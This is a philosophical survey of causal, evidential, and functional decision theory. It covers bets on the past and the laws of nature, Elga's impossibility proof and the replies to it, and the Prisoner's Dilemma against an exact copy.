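Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that causal theorists cannot settle the matter by appeal to the ordinary meaning of "cause". They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which he finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. Suppose saying it costs tuppence. A causal theorist may insist that causes never come later than their effects, but then has to explain why that rule should decide whether the tuppence is well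 spent. If the theorist instead calls something a cause only when it is rational to use it as a means, CDT cannot settle disputed cases, because we would need to know what is rational before we could know what causes what.

The second option is Price's own. It makes CDT agree with EDT in both Ahmed's bet and Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't help people who want to take Bet 2 in the first and both boxes in the second. The challenge about time order is still a good one, and Ahmed's bet makes it sharper, because Suzie loses $2 by knowing that the past does not depend on her act in the ordinary sense.

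### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson want to keep both Bet 2 and two-boxing. Their agent Simone is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. Betting on H wins her a $10,000 car if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. She also knows that if H is true, the laws of nature rule out her taking the bet. The expected value of betting under CDT is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, but if she bets she can only lose $10. Sandgren and Williamson accept that she would win the car if she bet and H were true. They deny that this is a reason to bet, because she is certain that winning would violate a law of nature.

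For each act, their selective causal decision theory first removes the states in which the agent knows that the act would violate the laws. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to sum to one and calculates expected utility as CDT does. For Suzie, this removes the states where P is true when evaluating Bet 1 and those where P is false when evaluating Bet 2, so Bet 1 has a value of −1 and Bet 2 a value of 1. In the usual Newcomb problem, the predictor makes mistakes and the agent knows of no combination of act and state that would break a law, so the theory removes no states and the agent takes both boxes.

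They insist that this is not a form of EDT. They exclude an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, and they do not treat the fact that an act would be bad news as a reason against it. They are less sure how confident the agent must be that a law would fail. If Suzie is only 99% sure that the past determines her choice, a rule that requires certainty leads her back to Bet 1. A lower threshold lets her take Bet 2, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary. They also consider making the answer depend on what she knows, and do not choose among these options.

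Kment shows that selective theory fails if a coin toss is added to the bet. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Losing costs nothing. Under determinism, P is false for anyone who takes Bet 1, so they win only if the coin landed heads, with probability 0.4. Anyone who takes Bet 2 wins if it landed tails, with probability 0.6. But each bet can be won or lost without breaking a law, so Kment argues that selective theory has no outcome to exclude. It then agrees with CDT, which prefers Bet 1 because it values Bet 1 at 0.6p + 0.4 and Bet 2 at 0.6p, where p is the probability of P.

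Sandgren and Williamson's formula excludes dependency hypotheses rather than outcomes, which changes the bets' scores but not the recommendation. If p is 0.5, Bet 1 scores about 0.57 and Bet 2 about 0.43. The hypothesis on which only Bet 1 wins covers every case of heads, including those in which P is true, and the theory cannot separate those cases from the rest.

### Facts the decision does not affect

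Kment bases his own rule on Fixity, the principle that an agent should never give weight to worlds that lack a fact it knows its decision doesn't affect. The decision affects neither the past nor the laws of nature, so the agent must not suppose a miracle or a different past. The agent can still be uncertain what the unaffected facts are. Under Kment's rule, it evaluates each act at worlds that match ours in all of these facts, on the assumption that the facts are compatible with the act.

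If taking Bet 1 is compatible with the actual past and laws, P is false and the bet loses $1. If taking Bet 2 is compatible with them, P is true and the bet wins $1. The same reasoning leads to Bet 2 in the twin case, and to the correct values of 0.4 and 0.6 when the coin is added.

Let ◇A mean that act A is compatible with the unaffected facts, and D that those facts settle whether the agent does A. Kment proves that his rule amounts to

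U(A) = P(D | ◇A) × EDT score of A given D + P(not D | ◇A) × CDT score of A given not D.

An agent certain of determinism should therefore follow EDT, and one certain that nothing settles its act should follow CDT. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and an even chance that the opaque box is full, an agent may believe that the past gives its act a probability of 0.9999 and still take both boxes, because two-boxing scores $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000. If it becomes certain that the past settles its act, two-boxing scores $11,000 and one-boxing $990,000, so it should take one box. Kment replies that this jump is unsurprising, because an agent with that certainty learns a great deal about the box from learning that an act is possible, while an agent who thinks the act is only very probable learns nothing about it.

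That explains the jump, but agents who are uncertain about determinism have a more serious problem. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, and uses the figures above for the two possibilities. By Kment's formula, one-boxing is better if P(D | ◇A) exceeds 1/980, which corresponds to about a 0.2% probability of determinism. An agent who follows Kment's rule wins Ahmed's bet without giving up CDT altogether, but in this Newcomb problem the rule recommends taking both boxes only if the agent is almost certain that determinism is false.

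## A bet on the laws of nature

On Lewis's reading of counterfactuals, choosing differently would have taken a miracle. Ahmed (2013) described a bet in which this reading makes CDT recommend denying a theory you believe. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) gives a simple version. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, hold without exception. You think D is more likely true than false. You can endorse it by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about giving the right answer.

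| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse D | 1 | 0 |
| Deny D | 0 | 1 |

You should obviously endorse D. To see why CDT can disagree, suppose that D has probability 0.9, that you are equally likely to endorse or deny it whether or not it is true, and that if D is false it would be false whatever you did. On Lewis's reading, the possibilities are:

| | Probability | If you endorsed D | If you denied D |
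|---|---|---|---|
| D true, you endorse it | 0.45 | right | right |
| D true, you deny it | 0.45 | wrong | wrong |
| D false | 0.1 | wrong | right |

In the top row, denying D would have taken a miracle, so D would have been false and your denial correct. In the middle row, endorsing D would have taken a miracle, so your endorsement would have been wrong. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives endorsing D a score of 0.45 and denying it 0.55. However likely you are to endorse D, denying it scores higher by the probability that D is false. Even if you were certain to endorse D, endorsing it would score 0.9 and denying it 1.

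Dorr's reading avoids this by keeping the laws fixed and letting the past differ slightly. Endorsing D then scores 0.9 and denying it 0.1. But Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe a parallel problem for this reading. A scientist who is certain of determinism has strong evidence that the universe was once in a particular exact state, and must endorse or deny that claim. If a different answer would have required a different past, CDT permits the scientist to deny the claim. Under each reading, CDT gives bad advice about bets on whatever that reading allows to vary.

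### Elga's proof

Elga shows that the difficulty is much more general. He calls a decision theory *suppositional* if it values an act A by

U(A) = Σ_w P_A(w) v(w),

where v(w) is the value of world w and P_A is the probability function that results from supposing A. The only requirement on P_A is that it be a probability function that gives A probability 1. EDT supposes A by conditioning on it, and Gibbard and Harper's theory does so with probabilities of counterfactuals. Lewis's average over dependency hypotheses also fits the definition, provided that the same method of supposition applies to every decision.

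Elga's other problem has the same agent, probabilities and two acts. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand. H describes only that state, so it can be true even if D is false. This time you do not care whether D is true. You greatly want H to be true, which is worth M, and slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth T.

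| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

This is the table for Newcomb's problem, with M as the million and T as the thousand. You cannot affect the state of the world in 1900, and keeping your hand down is better by T whatever that state was, so the causal argument for two-boxing seems to apply.

Elga proves that no suppositional theory recommends both endorsing D in every such law bet and keeping your hand down in every such Newcomb problem. If D is true and you raise your hand, then H must be true. If D is true and you keep it down, H must be false. The probabilities under each supposition therefore have this form:

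| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The numbers in each row are at least zero and sum to one. The proof has three steps:

1. In the law bet, endorsing D scores a and denying it scores d + f. A theory that recommends endorsing D needs d + f < a.
2. In the Newcomb problem, raising your hand scores M(a + b) and keeping it down scores Md + T. A theory that always recommends keeping it down needs a + b − d < T/M, however small T is compared with M. So a + b ≤ d, or a ≤ d − b.
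3. Together these give d + f < d − b, so b + f < 0. But neither b nor f can be negative.

A theory that recommends two-boxing whatever the prizes must make H at least as likely if you keep your hand down as if you raise it. With your hand down, H can be true only if D is false. The theory must therefore make D at least as likely to be false, supposing you deny it, as to be true, supposing you endorse it. Denying D is then at least as good as endorsing it.

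The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the same two rows of probabilities apply to both problems. Elga justifies this by giving the agent the same initial probabilities in each problem and using the same method of supposition for both. The proof also depends on the zeros, which require considering only possible worlds.

A related result limits the causal theorist's advice to hold fixed whatever you cannot influence. Suppose H and D each have the same probability whichever act you choose. Then a + b = d and a = e. Since d + e + f = 1, we get 2a + b + f = 1, so a is at most one half. But a is also the probability of D, so you cannot hold both probabilities fixed if you think D is more likely than not.

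EDT recommends endorsing D in the law bet, if the act is no evidence about D, and raising your hand in the Newcomb problem when M is large enough compared with T. The problem is more serious for causal theorists. Elga mentions that they could deny that the law bet has an obvious answer, perhaps because our acts influence the laws. He also mentions a non-suppositional rival, Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives both verdicts but faces counterexamples. Elga finds each of his assumptions attractive and does not say which one to reject.

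Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, shares Ahmed's judgement about the bet on the laws but not about the bet on the past. A causal theorist who agrees with Schwarz has the most reason to look for a theory that endorses both D and two-boxing.

### Law-abiding causal decision theory

Williamson and Sandgren think CDT gives the right answer in the law bet if the dependency hypotheses are "D is true" and "D is false". Endorsing D then scores 0.9 and denying it scores 0.1. These hypotheses are a natural choice because the truth of D decides which answer wins, and nobody thinks we can affect it. But D can serve as a dependency hypothesis only if it would stay true whichever answer you gave, and on Lewis's reading it would not. Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to meet this condition.

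One proposal uses *impossible worlds*, which are descriptions of how things could not be. The philosopher Daniel Nolan had argued that we need them to make sense of ordinary counterfactuals. If I had dropped a cup, the laws of physics and the early universe would have been the same. Under determinism, no possible world has the same laws and early universe but a dropped cup. Williamson and Sandgren therefore let the nearest world be an impossible one, with the actual past and laws but a different act. They require the impossibility to be minimal, because otherwise the nearest world where you deny D might be one where you both deny and endorse it.

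This removes the zeros from Elga's table. H and D can now both be true on the supposition that you keep your hand down, so their probabilities can stay the same whatever you do. CDT then recommends endorsing D and taking two boxes in Elga's Newcomb problem.

The drawback is that decision theory has to evaluate impossible outcomes. Schwarz had suggested a similar approach in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), but he was uneasy about assigning values to contradictions. Williamson and Sandgren answer that the value depends on which outcomes hold in the impossible world, so you win the bet if you endorse D there and D is true there.

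Their alternative uses only possible worlds and interprets the bet as being about whether D holds in the actual world. Scientists who argue about the laws care about the laws of the actual world, not the laws of a world where someone acted differently. On this interpretation, supposing another act does not change whether D holds in the actual world. This requires a theory of probability that lets people be uncertain about necessary truths, because a claim about what holds in the actual world has the same truth value in every possible world.

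A critic can also insist that the bet is on D itself, in whichever world the act would lead to. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this would not be a genuine decision, because the dependency hypotheses would depend on the act, and so CDT would give no advice. They consider this a small loss, since they have no clear intuition that a rational agent should be able to make such a bet.

Both versions make CDT overconfident in other cases. Suppose a physicist friend discovers that D determines that you will not endorse it. Your confidence in D and the payoffs stay the same, so CDT still recommends endorsing D, even though you can endorse it only if it is false. The version about the actual world also allows a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you don't. CDT recommends this bet to anyone who thinks the probability that they will take it is below 10/11.

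Williamson and Sandgren accept these as counterexamples to standard CDT. They respond with the selective theory they developed for Ahmed's bet on the past, which ignores outcomes that the agent knows would break the laws. The combined theory endorses D in the original bet and recommends taking both boxes in ordinary Newcomb problems. But if the agent in Elga's Newcomb problem is certain of D, the theory ignores the outcomes worth M + T and 0. Raising a hand is then worth M and keeping it down is worth T, so the theory recommends raising it. The theory therefore gives up the principle that one act is better than another if it is better in every state the agent cannot affect.

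### Separate models for the laws and the past

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow also wants to keep the past and the laws the same, but without impossible worlds. In his version of the law bet, you are certain that there are no miracles.

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

If choosing otherwise would take a miracle, people who take bet a get $10 but would have got $11 from bet b. People who take bet b get $1 but would have got nothing from bet a. CDT therefore recommends bet b, although people who take it can expect $9 less than people who take bet a. A bet on the initial conditions of the universe causes the same problem if choosing otherwise would change them.

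Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with causal models. For the law bet, the model has variables for the choice, whether there is a miracle, and the winnings. The choice and the miracle both affect the winnings, but the choice does not affect whether there is a miracle, so changing the choice does not violate the laws. In a separate model, changing the choice likewise leaves the initial conditions the same. CDT therefore recommends bet a in both cases.

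No model can combine the two. Gallow requires that every combination of values for a model's variables be possible, partly so that playing poker does not count as a cause of playing cards. But the initial conditions and the absence of miracles together entail your actual choice, so a model with variables for all three would have to allow an impossible combination, in which those initial conditions hold, no miracle occurs, and you choose differently.

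Gallow therefore accepts "if you had chosen otherwise, there would have been no miracle" and "if you had chosen otherwise, the initial conditions would have been the same", but does not infer that both would have been true together. This blocks Elga's proof because supposing an act no longer produces a single probability function over every combination of past and laws. The theory also doesn't settle whether to take a bet on the conjunction of the two claims, and Gallow thinks it is unclear what one should do then.

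Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, objects that this lack of a verdict is hard to accept. Suppose you are confident that there are no miracles and that the initial conditions are c. One deal pays $1 if there are no miracles and costs $1 otherwise. Another pays $1 if the initial conditions are c and costs $1 otherwise. On Gallow's theory, you should accept either deal, but the theory gives no verdict if the two are combined into a single deal. Schwarz finds it hard to see how combining them could make a difference.

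In the comments, Gallow replies that good bets on two propositions do not guarantee a good bet on their conjunction. If you accept a bet by flipping a coin, you might reasonably pay 50 cents to win a dollar if it doesn't land heads, or 50 cents to win a dollar if it doesn't land tails. But you should not bet that it will land neither way. Gallow is right about conjunctions, but Schwarz's package pays the *sum* of the two deals. The two coin bets together cost $1 and return $1, which is exactly as good as either fair bet alone. The example therefore doesn't explain why combining Schwarz's deals should make them impossible to evaluate.

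Schwarz also fits the laws and the past into one model. Suppose the laws have one of two forms, and a variable records only that one of these holds without exception. That variable and the initial conditions leave your choice open, so the model can include all three. You are then offered a bet that some well-known past event never happened. You decline, and would accept only under the other form of the laws, which leads to a history without the event. Keeping the variable and the initial conditions fixed therefore implies that if you had taken the bet, the event would not have happened.

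Gallow grants that a simplification in his paper causes this result. His earlier theory also requires a model's equations to hold in the worlds reached by changing its variables. Schwarz finds this requirement strange, because a world with a miracle may have a different causal structure from ours.

### What the context holds fixed

McNamara argues in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that what we hold fixed when we evaluate a counterfactual depends on the question we are asking. Suppose you decline a bet on a coin that is already in the air, and it lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true because we hold fixed how the coin landed. When you make a decision, the relevant question is how the outcomes depend causally on what you do. The possible answers to this question must be causally independent of your options and compatible with each of them.

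In the law bet, the question is whether D is true. With the answer held fixed, endorsing D scores 0.9 and denying it scores 0.1. In ordinary Newcomb problems, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, and with that answer held fixed, the theory recommends taking both boxes.

In Ahmed's bet on the past, you should take one bet if you hold fixed the past state of the world and the other if you hold fixed whether the laws hold. You cannot hold both fixed, because together they may rule out one of your options. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed and sets the probability of each counterfactual equal to the corresponding conditional probability. CDT then agrees with EDT and recommends the bet that people actually win.

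The same reasoning applies to Elga's Newcomb problem. If D has probability 0.9 whichever act you perform, H has probability at least 0.9 given that you raise your hand and at most 0.1 given that you don't. Raising your hand is therefore better when M is a million and T is a thousand. McNamara rejects Elga's claim that the argument for two-boxing applies here as much as in an ordinary Newcomb problem, because the argument works only if you ignore the question about the laws.

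That distinction is difficult to maintain. Suppose a predictor in 1900 used D to calculate whether you would raise your hand, and filled a box if the answer was yes. The box is full exactly when H is true, so the payoffs are those of Elga's problem. You can also ask whether D is true, which again seems to make the theory recommend one box. But this is a Newcomb problem in which you know how the predictor works. A causal theorist needs to explain why learning the predictor's method should change the advice when the contents of the box are still beyond your control.

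Elga's more general worry is that theories that use different suppositions in different contexts need a rule for choosing between them, and he sees no obvious rule for decisions that combine a bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem. McNamara's answer to competing questions is such a rule, but it settles such decisions by giving up what is distinctive about CDT.

### Credences that change during deliberation

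In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) rejects the assumption that you have the same probabilities when you act in each of Elga's two problems. She treats the laws as a predictor. Given the exact state of the world in 1900, D predicts either that you will raise your hand or that you won't, and H is the proposition that it predicts you will. As in Death in Damascus, becoming more confident that you will perform an act makes you more confident that the predictor predicted it. You start both problems with the same probability for H, but it may differ between them by the time you act.

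She illustrates this with choices between staying in Hoboken and taking a free bus to Secaucus. You begin 75% confident that you will stay, and a reliable predictor has left money according to where it expects you to go. In one problem, it left $10 in Hoboken if it expected you to stay and $15 in Secaucus if it expected you to leave. Under CDT, the expected value of staying is initially 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and that of leaving is 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. Under Skyrms's model of deliberation, you become certain that you will stay.

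In a Newcomb version, the predictor put $20 in your bank account if it expected you to stay, and you can collect another $5 by going to Secaucus. Leaving is better by $5 whatever the prediction, so you become certain to leave. An agent can't make both choices using the same *final* probabilities, but can make both after starting from the same initial probabilities. Fusco says that Elga's proof establishes only the first claim, and that a case against CDT would need to rule out the second.

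If you face Elga's problems at the same time, their payoffs add up to a new problem, so the contradiction does not return. Suppose you get $1,000 for keeping your hand down and another prize for judging D correctly. If that prize is $2,000, you have a strong reason to raise your hand and endorse D. If it is $100, keeping your hand down is better whatever the facts. Two-boxing is required only in the second case, because that is the only case where one act dominates the other.

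Fusco would also relax Skyrms's theory. She permits any act that looks at least as good as the alternatives once you are nearly certain of performing it, even if another act looks better on your initial probabilities. In the example with $10 and $15, both staying and leaving pass this test. Her version of CDT therefore still recommends two-boxing and betting on D, but it no longer always narrows the acceptable choices to one.

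Changing credences removes the contradiction in Elga's proof, but does not by itself produce both verdicts. On the miracle reading, denying D remains better by 0.1 even for someone certain to endorse D. On Dorr's reading, someone certain to keep their hand down still thinks H would probably be true if they raised it, so the argument for two-boxing fails. D remains more likely than not throughout deliberation, so Elga's other result still applies, and the agent can never treat both D and H as independent of its choice.

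To get the verdicts she wants, Fusco has to keep D's probability fixed across the acts in the law bet and H's fixed in the Newcomb problem. Supposing a different act would then have to change the past in the law bet and the laws in the Newcomb problem. She leaves open how supposition does this, arguing that an agent can deliberate well without deciding whether the past or the laws would have been different. That may be true of her New Jersey examples, where the payoffs depend only on a prediction. In Elga's problems, the payoffs depend on the laws and the past themselves, so the agent has to decide which would have been different before it can calculate the value of its acts.

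## A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, pit an agent against her psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. They reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know this. The agent cares only about her own payoff:

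| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nothing the agent does affects her twin, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. CDT therefore recommends defecting, and two agents who follow CDT get $1,000 each.

EDT recommends cooperating. If the twin is certain to make the same choice, cooperating yields $1,000,000 and defecting yields $1,000. If the twin is not certain to make the same choice, EDT still recommends cooperating when the probability of a match is above 0.5005. The threshold is the same in Newcomb's problem because the payoffs are the same, with a cooperating twin in place of a full box. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

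A causal theorist can therefore defend defecting in the same way as taking both boxes, but some causal replies to Newcomb's problem do not apply here. The theorist cannot say that a predictor is rewarding irrationality, because the other player is just a person with the same decision to make. Radford Neal's argument that CDT recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates you also fails, because it relies on the simulated person caring what the real one receives, and these players care only about themselves. Even if the agent did not know which of the two rooms she was in, defecting would still gain her $1,000 according to CDT.

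Self-knowledge does not remove the correlation either. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, you can see that your opponent has the same source code as you, and you can find out what the code outputs only by deciding. So even if you know all your beliefs and desires, you might not know your opponent's choice, which is that same output, until you have made your own.

### Two graphs for one game

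To use a causal model, you have to say what it would mean to measure each variable and to intervene on it. This is usually obvious, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that "my policy" is ambiguous in the twin case. The source code compiles into a policy on your machine and into the same policy on your twin's.

Your policy could be the physical result of compiling the code on your machine. Changing that result would change your choice and leave your twin's policy alone. The two policies are then siblings with a common cause, the source code:

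```
              source code
             │           │
             ↓           ↓
       your policy   twin's policy
             │           │
             ↓           ↓
       your choice   twin's choice
             │           │
             └→ payoff ←─┘
```

Or your policy could be the way the code compiles everywhere. Changing that would change your twin's policy too, so the twin's policy lies downstream of yours. MacDermott and colleagues call the result a logical-causal graph:

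```
       your policy ──→ twin's policy
             │           │
             ↓           ↓
       your choice   twin's choice
             │           │
             └→ payoff ←─┘
```

The upper arrow points from you to your twin only because the graph represents your point of view. Your twin would draw it the other way.

MacDermott and colleagues use the second graph to define FDT. Let D be the agent's choice, D̃ the decision rule that produces it, and U the payoff. With no observations to take into account, CDT chooses the act d that maximises E[U | do(D = d)] in the physical graph. FDT chooses the decision rule d̃ that maximises

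E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

in the logical-causal graph. Suppose the agent begins with probability 0.5 that the code cooperates. The possible calculations give these values in dollars:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the choice, physical graph (CDT) | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Intervene on the rule, physical graph | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Intervene on the rule, logical-causal graph (FDT) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
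| Condition on the choice, either graph (EDT) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that chooses a policy instead of a single act therefore still defects if it uses the physical graph. Intervening on its policy deletes the arrow from the source code to that policy, so the twin's policy keeps its original probability. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, intervening on the rule was enough for one-boxing because the rule was a physical cause of the prediction.

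This result depends on where the policy is in the causal history. An engineer who edited the source code before anyone compiled it would change both twins, so if the engineer wanted them to do well, CDT would recommend making them cooperate. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, applies CDT's causal idea of dependence to policies, and so has to explain what a policy is and when it exists. If the policy is the code before copying, the physical graph supports cooperation. But the agent that has to choose exists only after the copying, so on the physicalist view it cannot choose the original code, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot choose the disposition that the predictor has already examined.

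Yudkowsky and Soares write the intervention slightly differently. Their agent has probabilities P, a graph G and observations x, and performs the act a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)],

where V is the utility of the outcome. The variable FDT(P, G, x) represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure. The agent can include this variable in its model without knowing its value, much as someone can write "6288 + 1048" before working out the sum.

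Yudkowsky and Soares explain the arrow between the twins with the same sum. Two working calculators both show 7336, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the systems' behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) states the counterfactual explicitly: if one implementation had given a different result, the others would have too. Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

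FDT therefore treats the twin differently from a lesion that also causes smoking, whereas CDT ignores both correlations and the simplest form of EDT uses both. But the agent needs the graph before it can calculate anything, and nobody has a general method for deriving one from observation and experiment.

### Reasons to identify with the algorithm

Scott Garrabrant, in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, describes the contrast as one between "I am an algorithm" and "I am a physical object". He reads Yudkowsky and Soares's paper mainly as an informal argument for identifying with your algorithm. If he is right about the paper, the choice between the two graphs depends on whether the agent considers itself an algorithm or a physical object.

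Abram Demski's practical version of this idea is to "think as if you have control over all your instances". He means that an agent controls the mapping from inputs to outputs that its algorithm implements, not that it can replace the whole algorithm. He adds that a causal theorist may see an evidential agent as wrongly believing that it controls everything correlated with it, including its copies. On the algorithmic view, acting as if you control your copies is correct, even if the evidential agent's reasons are not quite right.

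The case for this view is most persuasive when the twins are deterministic programs with identical inputs. If they run on computers light years apart, no signal can travel between them before both have chosen. Barring a malfunction, they will still do the same thing, even if one acts on a whim or tries to break the match. If you were one of the programs and wanted the other to print a certain word, you could print it yourself. Only the two cells of the payoff table in which the choices match can therefore occur. CDT's scores of $500,000 and $501,000 are averages that also include the other two cells, so neither is the amount the agent should expect from the act being scored.

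Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about CDT in general. They argue that a causal agent imagines her physical act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

Some defenders of the algorithmic ontology also argue that only source code makes "the consequences of my act" well defined. A program that knows its own code can define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from the statement that this code outputs X. A physical agent has no comparable definition, because even an extremely intelligent one could not know its exact physical state. But humans do not know their own source code either, so it is unclear how the definition would apply to them. Even for a program, the definition requires an account of what follows from the statement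 when it is false. A physicalist can also reply that the concept of "deciding" may be useful even if it is vague. The agent can ask what to expect, given everything else it knows, if its brain goes through the process it calls deciding to do X.

Another argument is that the algorithmic ontology is more general, because algorithms can simulate physical systems. This might show that an algorithm can describe any physical agent, but not that the agent should regard itself as the algorithm instead of as one of the things running it. An argument from infinite universes has the same problem. There are only finitely many ways to arrange the atoms of a human body, so a large enough universe would probably contain exact copies of you. Someone who thinks that a copy in the next room is a second agent will think the same about a copy in another galaxy.

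### Reasons to remain a physical object

An evidential agent that considers itself one physical object, rather than an algorithm, still cooperates with its twin, because its choice is evidence about the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues argue that the distinction between the physical and algorithmic ontologies seems irrelevant to evidential theorists, because evidence about what you decide here and now is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa. They prefer to treat the two ontologies as two notions of causation.

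Some of the causal theories designed for bets on the past also seem to recommend cooperation between deterministic twins. If the agent is certain that choosing differently from its twin would break a law of nature, Sandgren and Williamson's selective theory excludes the two mismatched cells, which leaves $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting. Kment's rule gives the same figures, because it matches EDT for an agent certain of determinism. But if a stray particle might make one of the machines malfunction, a mismatch need not break any law, and the selective theory recommends defecting.

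In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Wolfgang Schwarz suggests changing what the agents want. If the agent cares as much about her twin's money as about her own, she counts $2,000,000 when both cooperate, $1,001,000 when only one does, and $2,000 when neither does. Cooperating is then better whatever the twin does, so CDT recommends it. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about others. This is a good answer to which agents to build, but it leaves open what selfish twins should do.

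A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy draws attention to an awkward feature of the algorithmic view. If I am the algorithm, both players are me, so it is odd for me to want money for only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent identifies with every instance of the algorithm when she predicts the results of her choice, but with only one when she values those results. These attitudes are consistent, since an agent can want anything, but then the claim that she is an algorithm cannot by itself explain her choice.

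A more basic objection is that algorithms are only abstractions we use to represent physical processes with inputs and outputs. On this view, two computers run the same program because one description fits both, and the description is not an additional thing that could make a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations, and that they speak of a function behind both systems only to simplify the explanation.

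*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) argues that FDT cannot remain neutral in this way. Though sympathetic to FDT, the essay holds that in some cases its advice makes sense only if you accept an unusual metaphysical claim, such as that you might be inside the abstract computation. In a comment, Wei Dai, who proposed an earlier theory of the same family, notes that he stated such an assumption openly, namely that his decision maker was a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. Another commenter replies that someone with ordinary metaphysical views can consider an act good when it belongs to the most successful strategy.

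The essay's main example is a victim who is already being blackmailed. Its argument is weaker for twins, because both twins exist and the match between them is an ordinary fact about two machines. An agent can act on that fact without believing that it lives in an abstract realm. But the agent still needs a reason to treat the match as a form of control, and the causal theorist denies that there is one.

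Schwarz considers cooperation with a twin plainly irrational, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also questions the claim that FDT performs better, a dispute that also arises over Newcomb's problem. Two FDT agents get $1,000,000 each and two CDT agents get $1,000 each, and he accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test would compare how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about. If the twin's choice counts as part of the problem, defecting always earns $1,000 more.

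He replies to the complaint about impossible interventions that causal theorists do not hold the output of the agent's decision function fixed. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine your decision function recommending one box. That seems right for a single agent. But in the twin case, the causal theorist has to imagine the same function giving a different output on another machine with the same input. This cannot happen if both machines are deterministic and work correctly. The theorist could suppose a small miracle in one of them, which is how Lewis handles determinism generally, but the bets on the past and the laws showed that this can cause problems.

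Schwarz's own counterexample concerns an agent who shares a decision procedure with his father. The son knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be a significant probability that the son would not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A causal agent would not have children and would have a much better life.

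One commenter objects that if fathers and sons always choose alike, the father must have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on without end. Schwarz answers that he never meant the match to be perfect. The case is coherent with an imperfect match, and it is a serious problem for the idea that you control all your instances. The son and his father run the same procedure, like the twins. But the son already has the benefit his choice is supposed to secure, and cooperating with a twin seems more reasonable partly because you do not yet know what she has done.

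### How similar a copy has to be

Exact copies with identical inputs are the simplest case. MacDermott and colleagues note that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but that people can duplicate an AI system's source code or model weights. Even exact copies may receive different inputs. Suppose you have a blue hat and your twin has a red one. Your decision function's output for "blue" and its output for "red" are separate mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula intervenes on the output for the agent's own inputs, so it changes the twin's choice only if the graph links the two outputs. A programmer who could show that the code ignores colour would have good grounds for such a link. The grounds are less clear for other differences. For example, learning that your twin has already chosen, when she has not learned this about you, may affect your reasoning much more than hat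 colour would.

It might seem that the agent could avoid this problem by choosing a whole policy for both colours. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, and that this matters in some problems with several agents. Suppose the agent evaluates each policy before learning which hat it has, and considers the two colours equally likely:

| Policy | Payoff with blue hat | Payoff with red hat | Average |
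|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Defect in blue, cooperate in red | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
| Cooperate in blue, defect in red | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
| Always defect | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Always cooperating has the highest average payoff. But an agent that already knows its hat is blue would get the most from the second policy, and its twin would get the most from the third. So choosing a policy leads to cooperation only if the agents ignore what they know about their hats.

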